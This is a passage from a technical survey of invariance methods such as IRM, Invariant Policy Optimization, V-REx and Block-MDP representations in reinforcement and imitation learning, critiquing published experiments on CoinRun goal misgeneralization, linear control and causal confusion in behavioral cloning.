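$$\big(1 - P^\pi(s, a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde Q\big),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tilde Q$ is the average over all other state-action pairs with the same representation. If one pair makes up 95% of the data for its representation, the first factor is 0.05. For a pair that makes up 5%, it is 0.95. Rare cases therefore count for more, which weakens habits.

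In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages handled unfamiliar trajectories, while agents trained with plain returns did not. The benefit comes from learning in finite batches, because subtracting a baseline makes no difference when gradients are exact. Using advantages does not always solve the problem, since PPO normally uses them and still failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau finds that batch size and how an implementation normalizes advantages can strongly affect the result.

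An agent can also choose actions that make its data more informative. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) studies agents trained for *empowerment*, meaning control over their surroundings, and traces the invariances in their representations to the data the agents collect.

### Return depends on more than the reward's direct causes

IRM needs a target to predict, and the immediate reward is too narrow for an agent that plans ahead. In the CartPole benchmark, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, so a representation that keeps only these two variables predicts it perfectly in every environment. But an upright pole may be still or about to fall, and the return (the total reward over time) differs between these cases even though the immediate reward is the same. The agent therefore also needs the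 velocities of the cart and the pole.

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) formalize this for a *Block MDP* family, a set of environments that share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in how the states appear to the agent. For a dishwashing robot, these could be kitchens with different wallpaper. Each observation must identify its hidden state uniquely, because if the same observation could come from two states with different values, no representation of single observations could predict both values correctly.

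Their Theorem 1 covers observations made up of separate variables. Let $S_R$ be the variables that the reward function uses, and let $S$ contain these and all their ancestors, meaning the variables that influence them directly or indirectly through the dynamics. In every environment of the family, if two observations agree on $S$, then for every action they have the same expected reward and the same distribution over the next values of $S$.

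The proof relies on $S$ containing the causes of everything in it. The next values of $S$ then depend only on the action and the current values of $S$. Applying this one step at a time shows that $S$ is enough to predict return under any policy that uses only $S$. The set of direct causes of reward doesn't contain all of its own causes. In CartPole, it includes the angle but not the angular velocity, which affects the next angle.

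For linear systems, Zhang and colleagues find $S$ by running invariant causal prediction (ICP) repeatedly. They first find the variables that stably predict the reward, then the variables that predict the next values of that first set, and continue until no new variables appear.

The paper's appendix requires that environments not alter the reward's ancestors, which limits the theorem considerably. Kitchens may differ in their wallpaper, but one can't have a wet floor that changes how the robot moves, because the same hidden state would then lead to different futures in different kitchens. ICP might still find the right variables, but their current values would no longer determine what happens next.

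The condition also makes the variables harder to find. If none of the environments intervenes on the ancestors and the same policy acts on the hidden state in each, the reward has the same distribution everywhere. The empty set then passes ICP's test, and ICP returns no variables. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that ICP can identify the variables assumes that the environments meet Peters and colleagues' conditions on interventions. In a decision problem, the agent can create the necessary variation by following different policies, which changes how often each state occurs without changing the dynamics. IRM is less prone to returning an empty result because its risk term favors informative features.

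Too little variation in irrelevant variables causes the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues show that if an irrelevant variable is constant in every training environment, a representation that includes it can look valid in training and fail once the variable changes.

A learned representation will be only approximately right, and errors accumulate over time. Let $J_R$ be the largest error in the predicted reward and $J_D$ the largest distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next representation. Let $L$ limit how quickly the policy's value can change with the representation, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Zhang and colleagues prove that

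$$\big|Q^\pi(x,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\Phi(x),a)\big| \le \frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1-\gamma},$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the true value of an action and $\bar Q^\pi$ is its value in the learned model. If both errors are 0.01 and $L = 1$, the bound is 0.01 for a one-step problem ($\gamma = 0$), 0.19 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1.99 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors should shrink with the total number of samples, so that a few environments may be enough. But $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the worst errors over all observations, including those in new environments, so a low average training error does not limit them. Another bound in the paper limits the model's average error in a new environment to its training error plus a term proportional to the distance between the distributions of states visited in the training and new environments, as the representation encodes them. A policy that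 leads the agent into unfamiliar states therefore weakens the guarantee even if the dynamics stay the same.

### When the best action differs between environments

Another approach is to apply the invariance constraint to the policy itself. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, replace the classifier with a rule $\pi$ that chooses actions from the representation. With $J^e$ for the expected return in environment $e$, their objective is

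$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi} \sum_{e} J^e(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} J^e(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

They note that the differences between training environments must leave the optimal actions unaffected. A simple example shows what happens otherwise.

An agent chooses between a risky route and a safe one. The risky route gives a reward of 1 if the agent gets through and 0 if it slips, while the safe route always gives 0.6. On the risky route, the agent slips 10% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other. The reward rule is invariant because each outcome has the same reward in both environments, but the expected reward of the risky route is 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

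If the agent takes the risky route with probability $q$, it earns $0.6 + 0.3q$ on average in the first environment and $0.6 - 0.2q$ in the second. The best $q$ is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so no fixed choice is optimal in both.

If the agent can see whether the path is icy, the rule "take the risky route only when it looks dry" can be optimal in both environments. To support this rule, the representation must keep a feature that distinguishes the environments. Some methods remove such features. For example, the nonlinear method of Zhang and colleagues trains $\Phi$ so that a classifier cannot predict which environment an observation came from. That makes sense in a Block MDP family, where the differences between environments are irrelevant to the task, but here it would remove the information the agent needs.

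If the agent can't see the ice, it can still learn from experience. Suppose each episode has ten trips with the same slip rate, and a slip loses the agent only that trip's reward. The table gives the average reward per trip.

| Rule | Slip rate 0.1 | Slip rate 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Always safe | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Risky until the first slip, then safe | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
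| Best route, slip rate known in advance | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The third rule has the best average of the three that don't require knowing the slip rate. But it also violates the constraint, because always taking the risky route earns more in the first environment. An agent that has to discover the slip rate by trial will usually earn less than one that knows it, so a good adaptive policy is not an invariant policy in IRM's sense.

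### Limited training as a hidden variable

The slip rate is a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem *partially observable*. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that generalization in reinforcement learning is usually a partially observable problem, even when the agent can observe the full state. After limited training, many different MDPs are consistent with what the agent has seen. Deploying the agent is like drawing one of these MDPs at random without telling the agent which one. The paper calls this problem an *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable MDP). If the prior over MDPs is right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

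The best policy in a POMDP generally uses memory, because earlier observations and rewards help reveal the hidden part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this by turning image classification into a repeated guessing game. The agent guesses an image's label, loses one point for each wrong guess, and continues until it is right or has made 20 guesses. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 images gave the same answer at every step, so if its first guess on a new image was wrong, all the others were too.

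Suppose that, given the training data, a new image has an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. An agent that always guesses "shirt" averages 4 errors, because it makes 20 errors whenever the image is a coat. An agent that guesses "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat" averages 0.2 errors. The best agent without memory guesses at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, and averages about 0.8 errors.

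The difficulty disappears if one policy is optimal in every MDP the agent might face, because the agent then doesn't need to know which one it is in. Invariant policies are meant for this case. But being optimal in nearly every MDP is not enough. In one of the paper's proofs, "stay" always earns 0, while "switch" earns 1 per step in one MDP and loses $c$ per step in the other. If the second MDP has a probability of 1% and $c = 199$, always switching is optimal with 99% probability but loses an average of 1 point per step. Choosing actions at random loses half as much, and always staying loses nothing.

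A policy can also be optimal in every training environment but poor in a new one. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. With few training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so reading the map is optimal in all of them. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is better in new zoos. An invariance constraint over the training zoos would not reveal this, because it covers only zoos whose maps the robot has already learned.

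LEEP trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and keeps them similar. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of them favors. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. These results are evidence for taking uncertainty into account, but LEEP does not enforce invariance.

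### Where could the dummy scalar go?

The IRM-v1 penalty is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to a dummy scalar $w$, and Arjovsky and colleagues justify it for convex losses. An agent has several outputs that $w$ could apply to, and the choice affects what the penalty measures. The arguments and examples below are derived from the formula and are not published results.

Many policies give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. If $w$ multiplies these scores, it acts as an inverse temperature, so a larger $w$ makes the policy more deterministic. By the policy gradient theorem, the derivative of the return with respect to $w$ is proportional to the average, over visited states, of the covariance between an action's score and its value $Q$. This covariance is close to zero in any state where the policy almost always takes the same action,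 even if that action is bad.

In the slip example with a single trip, let $z$ be the risky route's score minus the safe route's, so $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivatives in the two environments are $0.3\,z\,q(1-q)$ and $-0.2\,z\,q(1-q)$.

| Score difference $z$ | Chance of risky route | Total expected reward | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.27 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.30 | 0.00014 |
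| 10 | 99.995% | 1.30 | 0.00000003 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 1.20 | 0.00000003 |

For any penalty weight, the objective approaches its best value as $z$ grows without limit. In that limit, IRM-v1 selects the risky route, as ordinary training on both environments would. The penalty approaches zero even though the risky route is the wrong choice in one environment. If training starts near $z = 0$ under a heavy penalty, the policy may instead keep choosing the two routes with nearly equal probability, which is the counterpart of the useless zero predictor.

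The same scalar works better in classification because cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. If a two-class model gives the wrong class a score of 10, the derivative of the loss is about 10. Expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so it doesn't penalize confident errors this way. Adding a bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$, changes the first derivative to $z\,(0.3 - \tau z)\,q(1-q)$, which still approaches zero for large $z$.

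Return is also not concave in $w$, so the corresponding risk is not convex. Even in this one-step example, return follows an S-shaped curve, and over many steps $w$ also changes which states the agent visits. A zero derivative may therefore indicate a flat stretch instead of an optimum. Sonar and colleagues mention that policy optimization is non-convex even for a standard linear control problem, though gradient descent can still find the best policy there if there is only one environment and the agent observes the full state. For continuous actions such as steering angles, $w$ could scale the action itself, which would avoid the vanishing derivative, but the best action would still need to be the same in every environment.

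**On a value function**, the loss is a squared error, typically $(w\,Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s'))^2$, where $r$ is the reward and $V(s')$ is the predicted value of the next state. The convexity problem disappears if we hold the target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, fixed. Zhang and colleagues added IRM to the loss of the *critic*, the network that predicts return, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues also suggest regularizing the critic for invariance. But the target changes whenever the policy does, so a feature that is stable early in training may not be stable later. The target also depends on the environment's dynamics, even if the best action doesn't.

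To see why this matters, change the payment for the safe route from 0.6 to 0.3. The risky route, worth 0.9 or 0.4, is now better in both environments, so there is no conflict between them. Let the value function assign $a$ to the risky route and $b$ to the safe one, with equal amounts of data on each. The penalty is zero in both environments when

$$a^2 + b^2 = 0.9\,a + 0.3\,b \quad \text{and} \quad a^2 + b^2 = 0.4\,a + 0.3\,b .$$

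Subtracting gives $a = 0$, and the solution with the lower risk has $b = 0.3$. An agent that acts on these values takes the safe route, which is wrong in both environments. The penalty requires stable values, although a stable ranking of the routes is enough for the agent to choose correctly. Effect-invariance, the relaxed condition from the bandit setting, doesn't hold here either, because the difference between the routes is 0.6 in one environment and 0.1 in the other.

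With an imitation loss, the target is an expert's action. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) proposes this version of IRM, with a policy in place of the classifier. If the loss is cross-entropy on the expert's actions, the problem is close to supervised learning, and confident errors produce large derivatives.

When the penalty is applied to **a model of rewards and next states**, the targets don't depend on the policy as long as the representation is Markov. In the slip example, the penalty would correctly reflect that the chance of slipping differs between environments but the reward for each outcome does not. However, $\Phi$ also produces the next-state features that the model has to predict, so a constant representation predicts its own next value perfectly. If rewards are rare, it predicts most of them well too. Zhang and colleagues prevent this collapse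 in their nonlinear method by adding a decoder that must predict the full next observation. The decoder also receives a second set of features specific to each environment, so that $\Phi$ doesn't have to encode the wallpaper.

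## What happened when invariance was tried in reinforcement learning?

Three studies from 2020 tried invariance in simulated control tasks. Each reported better results than ordinary training on the pooled environments, but none got those results with IRM-v1. Two of the studies ran IRM as a baseline, and in both it did worse than the proposed method.

| Experiment | What changed between environments | What had to be invariant | Role of IRM-v1 |
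|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar and colleagues, linear control | Distracting sensor readings | The best policy | None |
| Sonar and colleagues, colored keys | Color of the key | The best policy | None |
| Sonar and colleagues, door opening | Friction in the hinge | The best policy | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, Cheetah | Background color | Features that predict reward and the next state | Baseline, on a model's prediction error |
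| Zhang and colleagues, CartPole | Scale of a copied state variable | Features that predict reward and the next state | Baseline, on the critic's loss |
| *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, finger and walker | Scale of copied state variables | The size of the risk | Baseline, probably on a reward predictor |

### Invariance as a game

Sonar and colleagues' Invariant Policy Optimization (IPO) looks for a policy that acts on a shared representation and is optimal in every training environment. Rather than using a gradient penalty, it adapts an idea from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020), which turned IRM's constraint into a game.

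In the game, each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of all of them. Training adjusts one environment's classifier at a time to lower the risk in that environment, holding the others fixed. The game is at a *Nash equilibrium* when no such adjustment helps. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. With two environments, the argument is short:

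1. Suppose the average $w = (w_1 + w_2)/2$ is optimal in both environments. Changing $w_1$ only replaces $w$ with another classifier, which cannot have a lower risk in environment 1. The same holds for $w_2$, so this is an equilibrium.
2. Suppose instead that the game is at an equilibrium, but some classifier $w'$ has a lower risk than $w$ in environment 1. Setting $w_1 = 2w' - w_2$ would make the average equal to $w'$ and lower the risk, which contradicts the equilibrium.

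The proof requires only that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. It does not require convexity, so it carries over to policies and returns, where a zero derivative need not indicate an optimum. For discrete actions, Sonar and colleagues average the scores that each environment's policy gives to an action, then turn the averages into probabilities. For continuous actions, they average the means and standard deviations of Gaussian distributions. Step 2 can fail for the standard deviations, because $2\sigma' - \sigma_2$ may be negative.

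Ahuja and colleagues let the environments take turns, but they note that no known method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in games of this kind. On a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothes, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the model relied on color, and about 75%, when it mostly did not. They stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose from the accuracy plot. This stopping rule makes sense only if one already knows that the less accurate model is better.

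The game's main advantage over IRM-v1 in these supervised tests was that its results varied less between runs. Over ten runs on Colored MNIST, its better version averaged 59.9% test accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, while IRM-v1 averaged 62.8% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. On the clothing images, it averaged 70.2% (standard deviation 1.5 points) and IRM-v1 averaged 55.3% (12.4 points). On two other datasets, the average accuracies were within about two points of each other, and IRM-v1 again varied more.

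### What the identity representation leaves out

Sonar and colleagues usually left $\Phi$ as the identity, so the policy received the raw observation. They reasoned that the policy can learn to ignore the key's color by itself, and they found no significant benefit from also updating $\Phi$. Ahuja and colleagues support this choice with a theorem, but it covers only invertible representations, which discard no information.

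That limitation matters when a spurious feature carries extra information. In Colored MNIST, the probability of each label given both digit and color differs between the two training environments, so no classifier on the raw image is optimal in both. If the classifiers are unrestricted, the game has no equilibrium, which may be why the accuracy kept oscillating.

If some policy on the raw observation *is* optimal in every training environment, the constraint has a different weakness, which the paper does not discuss. Such a policy earns the highest possible return in each environment and therefore the highest possible total, so any other policy with the same total must also be optimal in every environment. The invariant policies are then exactly those that maximize the pooled return, so IPO with an identity representation has the same solutions as ordinary training. If IPO generalizes better,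 it must be because its training procedure finds a different one of those solutions.

### Linear control with distractors

The linear control task shows how many solutions there can be. The state and the action are each a list of 20 numbers, and the next state is a fixed linear function of both. The agent tries to minimize the sum of the squared states and actions over time. It observes a copy of the state, rotated the same way in every environment, and up to 2,000 distractor readings, which mix the same state differently in each environment. An agent can control the system perfectly in training by relying on the distractors, but that policy fails when the mixing changes.

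The table gives the average cost in a new environment over ten seeds, with standard deviations. Lower is better, and an oracle with direct access to the state has a cost of 32.1. The "two-layer" baseline is ordinary training with a policy written as the product of two matrices, which earlier work had found to generalize better.

| Training environments | Distractors | Gradient descent | Two-layer | IPO, identity $\Phi$ | IPO, learned $\Phi$ |
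|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 71.3 ± 2.1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 53.9 ± 1.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 45.3 ± 0.45 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 94.7 ± 8.2 | 79.1 ± 3.4 | 59.4 ± 2.2 | 62.0 ± 1.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 46.3 ± 2.4 | 36.3 ± 0.5 | 42.5 ± 2.0 | 38.5 ± 0.6 |

With many distractors, IPO's advantage is several times the spread between seeds. With only 100 distractors, the two-layer baseline performs best, and the version of IPO with a learned $\Phi$ comes closest to it, perhaps because its policy is also a product of two matrices.

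The constraint cannot explain IPO's advantage. With 1,000 distractors, a policy has 1,020 weights for each of the 20 action values, and being optimal in one environment fixes only 20 combinations of those weights. Two environments fix 40 combinations, and determining the policy would take 51 environments. The policies that remain possible are all optimal in training and so satisfy the constraint, but their costs in a new environment vary widely. The one with the smallest weights would have a cost of about 36, compared with 32.4 for the oracle, according to a calculation from the published set-up. Gradient descent and IPO both ended up far from 36.

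Averaging may be part of the explanation. Some combinations of weights have no effect on the training cost, so the training objective gives no reason to change their random starting values, which add noise to the actions in a new environment. If IPO's policies start from independent random weights, the average of two policies starts with half the variance of that noise, and the average of ten starts with a tenth. It is unclear how much of this difference remains after training, because Sonar and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's step separately and so changes these combinations too. They did not test a baseline that averages several policies without playing the game, so their results cannot separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the game. They also trained IPO at half the learning rate of the baselines in all three tasks.

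### Keys and doors

In the colored-key task, an agent in a small grid world must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Sonar and colleagues trained the agent on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green ones, and tested it with grey keys. The software encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so grey is well outside the training range.

IPO and the PPO baseline both earned an average reward of 0.94 with the training colors. With grey keys, PPO earned 0.80 ± 0.12 and IPO earned 0.85 ± 0.03 over ten seeds. The gain of 0.05 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the evidence that IPO's average is higher is weak. The difference in spread is clearer, but averaging two networks could also reduce the spread.

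The door task changes the physics instead of the appearance. A simulated robot with a hook must open doors whose hinges have a friction of 0 or 0.1 in training and 1.1 to 1.5 in the test. At a friction of 1.5, PPO opened 78.2 ± 13.7% of the doors and IPO opened 81.0 ± 12.6%. With five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is about eight points, so the 2.8-point gain could easily be chance. IPO also led by 2.0 to 4.0 points at the four lower test frictions, but those results come from the same trained policies, so they are not separate evidence.

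Robots trained with IPO pulled the handle with the inside of the hook on all five seeds. Those trained with PPO used the outside on three seeds, the inside on one, and a mixture on the last. Pulling with the outside works when a door swings freely but is less reliable when the door is stiff. This is the only one of the three tasks in which the learned behavior gives some reason to think that IPO found a more reliable strategy, and five seeds is a small sample.

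In both of these tasks, IPO used the identity representation, and most of its gains were small compared with the spread between seeds. Neither fact fits well with the survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, which lists IPO among methods that explicitly construct invariant representations and significantly improve generalization.

### Hiding the environment from the representation

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach for Block MDP families, in which environments differ only in how the same hidden states appear. Their nonlinear method learns a model of the world with several parts:

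1. A shared encoder $\Phi$ extracts the features that should matter in every environment, and a separate encoder for each environment extracts the rest.
2. One model predicts the next shared features, and another predicts the next environment-specific features.
3. A decoder combines the two predictions into a predicted next observation, and a reward model predicts reward from the shared features.
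4. A classifier tries to identify the environment from $\Phi$'s output, while $\Phi$ learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible.

The overall loss is

$$J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\Phi)),$$

where $J_D$ and $J_R$ are the errors in the predicted observation and reward, and $H(C(\Phi))$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the classifier's guess.

Step 4 matches feature distributions, which is safe in a Block MDP family as long as the agent visits the same hidden states equally often in every environment. But if one kitchen's dirty dishes are always by the window, the classifier can identify that kitchen from the position of the dishes, so training pushes $\Phi$ to discard that position even though the robot needs it.

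The Cheetah experiment tests prediction, not control. Cheetah is a simulated running robot from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of physics tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on images with two background colors and measured its error on images with two other colors. Its error was lower than that of the same method trained in one environment, a model trained on the pooled images, and a version with IRM's gradient penalty. The IRM version's error started much higher and fell very slowly, and they found this version "very brittle to tune in practice." They report the results as curves over ten seeds and give no numbers for the gain.

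In the CartPole experiment, the agent had to swing a pole upright and balance it, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that trains a policy and a critic on stored experience. Zhang and colleagues added noise to one of the true state variables and gave the agent an exact copy of that variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. The observation also included a number identifying the environment. One baseline was IRM "implemented on the critic loss," so IRM has been tested directly on a value function.

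The paper's own method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than either IRM or SAC trained on the pooled data. This result also comes from ten seeds and is shown only as curves. A small gap does not by itself show that a policy is good, since a poor policy can do equally badly in training and testing. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the adversarial classifier, because the full method adds a model of the dynamics.

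IRM's failure here is unsurprising because a critic that receives both the copied variable and the environment number can learn to divide the copy by 1 or by 2, which is optimal in both training environments. This solution satisfies IRM's constraint because the critic's inputs never take the same values in both environments, so there is nothing to compare. The adversarial classifier makes this solution harder to reach because the encoder in this experiment, a single linear layer, cannot do the division itself and would have to pass on information that reveals the environment.

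### V-REx in control

V-REx penalizes differences in risk between environments instead of differences in the best classifier. Krueger and colleagues tested it on a set-up very similar to the CartPole experiment, and the two papers share an author, so the results are not fully independent. The observation was again a noisy version of the state plus exact copies of one or two of its variables, scaled by 1 and 2 in training and by 3 in the test. An additional network predicted the next three rewards from the agent's representation and its next three actions. The exact copies help predict these rewards, but their relation to reward changes with the scale. This suggests that the penalties applied to the reward predictor, although Krueger and colleagues do not say so explicitly.

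Krueger and colleagues chose the penalty weight and schedule on CartPole, then ran the agents on two other tasks, spinning an object with a finger and making a two-legged figure walk. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ordinary training over ten runs per task. They report the results only as curves, as in the other study.

They had expected reinforcement learning to favor V-REx in one way and IRM in another. Chance and the agent's own behavior change which states the agent visits, which should favor V-REx, but both also make some environments harder to predict than others, which should favor IRM. They conclude that the first effect was stronger in these tasks.

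The V-REx objective has a loophole like the one in the CartPole experiment, even without an environment number. Suppose the noisy reading of a variable is 1.0 and the copy is 2.0. The scale is then almost certainly 2, so the true value is 1.0. A network that learned to compare the two readings would predict reward almost equally well in both training environments, which would satisfy both V-REx's requirement and IRM's. But it would not have been trained on a scale of 3, so V-REx's success suggests that the network did not learn this rule, or did not rely on it much.

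Tuning the penalty weight on a separate task is better practice than tuning it on the test tasks, but it assumes that one weight suits several problems. One weight may not suit even all of a single problem. In the film-review experiment in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, the strongest IRM-v1 penalty left some reliance on the actor's name in negative reviews but reversed the name's effect in positive ones.

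Another practical obstacle is that IRM needs a label showing which environment each example came from. *Learning Causal Models Online* (2020) trained IRM on a stream of data without these labels, and it failed to detect the spurious features despite a large hyperparameter search. Adding a replay buffer, the store of past experience that methods like SAC rely on, did not help, because sampling from it mixes the environments together. IRM worked when it was given the hidden variable that distinguished the environments. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping a separate buffer for each environment, but an agent in the real world may not know when it has moved from one environment to another.

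### No newer tests turned up

A short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no new test of IRM-v1 on a policy or value loss. Recent overviews still rely on the 2020 studies. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues cite IPO as an example and include invariance regularization only as an optional step in their general algorithm. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites the Block MDP method in its literature review.

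*Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an "invariance penalty" to the value function and a separate consistency penalty to the policy, but both concern a different kind of invariance from IRM's. Its algorithm learns transformations of states and actions that leave their value unchanged, as a mirror image might, and encourages the agent to treat the original and transformed versions alike. It also uses the transformations to create extra training data. Unlike IRM, it does not require several environments or a classifier that is optimal in all of them.

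### Randomizing the environments instead

Researchers who control the simulator can vary the spurious feature directly and train in the ordinary way. In a rough comparison from the linear control results, the gradient-descent baseline with ten environments had a cost of 68.8, lower than the 78.8 of identity-representation IPO with two. If extra environments are easy to generate, adding them can help more than changing the method, although IPO did better at the same number of environments. Sonar and colleagues suggest doing both, by generating new environments at random and training IPO on them.

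The best-known evidence on randomization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The game can generate as many levels as researchers want, but the coin is always at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go right" are equally good strategies in training.

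Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

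Adding more levels of the same kind does not solve the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 with the coin in a different place, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. Even this figure does not show that the agent was looking for the coin, because an agent that runs right will often hit it by accident.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomization helped further. It is surprising that 2% was enough, because an agent that ignored the coin in those levels would have lost less than 1% of the total reward, assuming it still got a randomly placed coin 59% of the time.

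The coin's position does not have to vary across the whole level either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the test levels. But a maze task needed far more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

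Randomization also requires someone to think of the right feature to vary. In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then put a yellow gem and a red line in the maze, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes where the red line was in the way. The training data contained no evidence about whether color or shape mattered.

The CoinRun agents also raise a problem for invariance penalties on the critic. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, so it had learned a shortcut too. The policy's shortcut was different. When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value was highest just before the wall. A penalty that corrected the critic might therefore leave the policy's shortcut in place.

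Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might help an agent identify the true cause of its reward, but they did not test this. The standard CoinRun levels would give the method no variation to use, because the coin is always at the right end. Placing the coin elsewhere in a few levels would provide that variation, but ordinary PPO already does much better with this change, which leaves less for an invariance penalty to improve.

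## Does invariance help agents that learn by imitation?

Invariance can help an imitating agent ignore misleading cues, but it gives no guidance in situations the expert never demonstrated. The simplest form of imitation, *behavioral cloning*, is supervised learning with an expert's observations as inputs, the expert's actions as labels, and usually a cross-entropy loss. This is close to the setting IRM was designed for until the agent starts to act. Its actions then help determine what it observes, but its training data contain only what the expert observed.

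### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's observations. If its mistakes did not affect later inputs, it would make about $T\epsilon$ of them in $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why the number can instead be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. A mistake at any of the $T$ steps may lead to observations unlike any in the training data, and the policy could then be wrong at every remaining step.

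They cite an example with exact numbers, in which a model predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous symbol, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With two possible symbols, one mistake can make every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. The chance of a wrong prediction is $\epsilon$ at the first step and then rises toward one half. Adding up the chances for all $T$ steps gives the expected number of mistakes:

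$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}.$$

For an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Steps | Mistakes with correct inputs | Mistakes with its own outputs as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475 |

Over 1,000 steps, a model that was 99% accurate in training does little better than guessing.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in each situation the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The extra cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

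Cloning does not always compound errors this badly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss and a deterministic expert. It bounds a squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of whole trajectories by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The trajectory length $T$ does not appear in the bound. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.034. The bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so it can hold only if the candidates include the expert's policy.

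### Copying the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a driving policy whose camera image includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well, and the policy learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. The same model trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

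The sign of this failure is that an agent performs worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues reproduced it by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had lower loss on held-out data but scored lower in the game.

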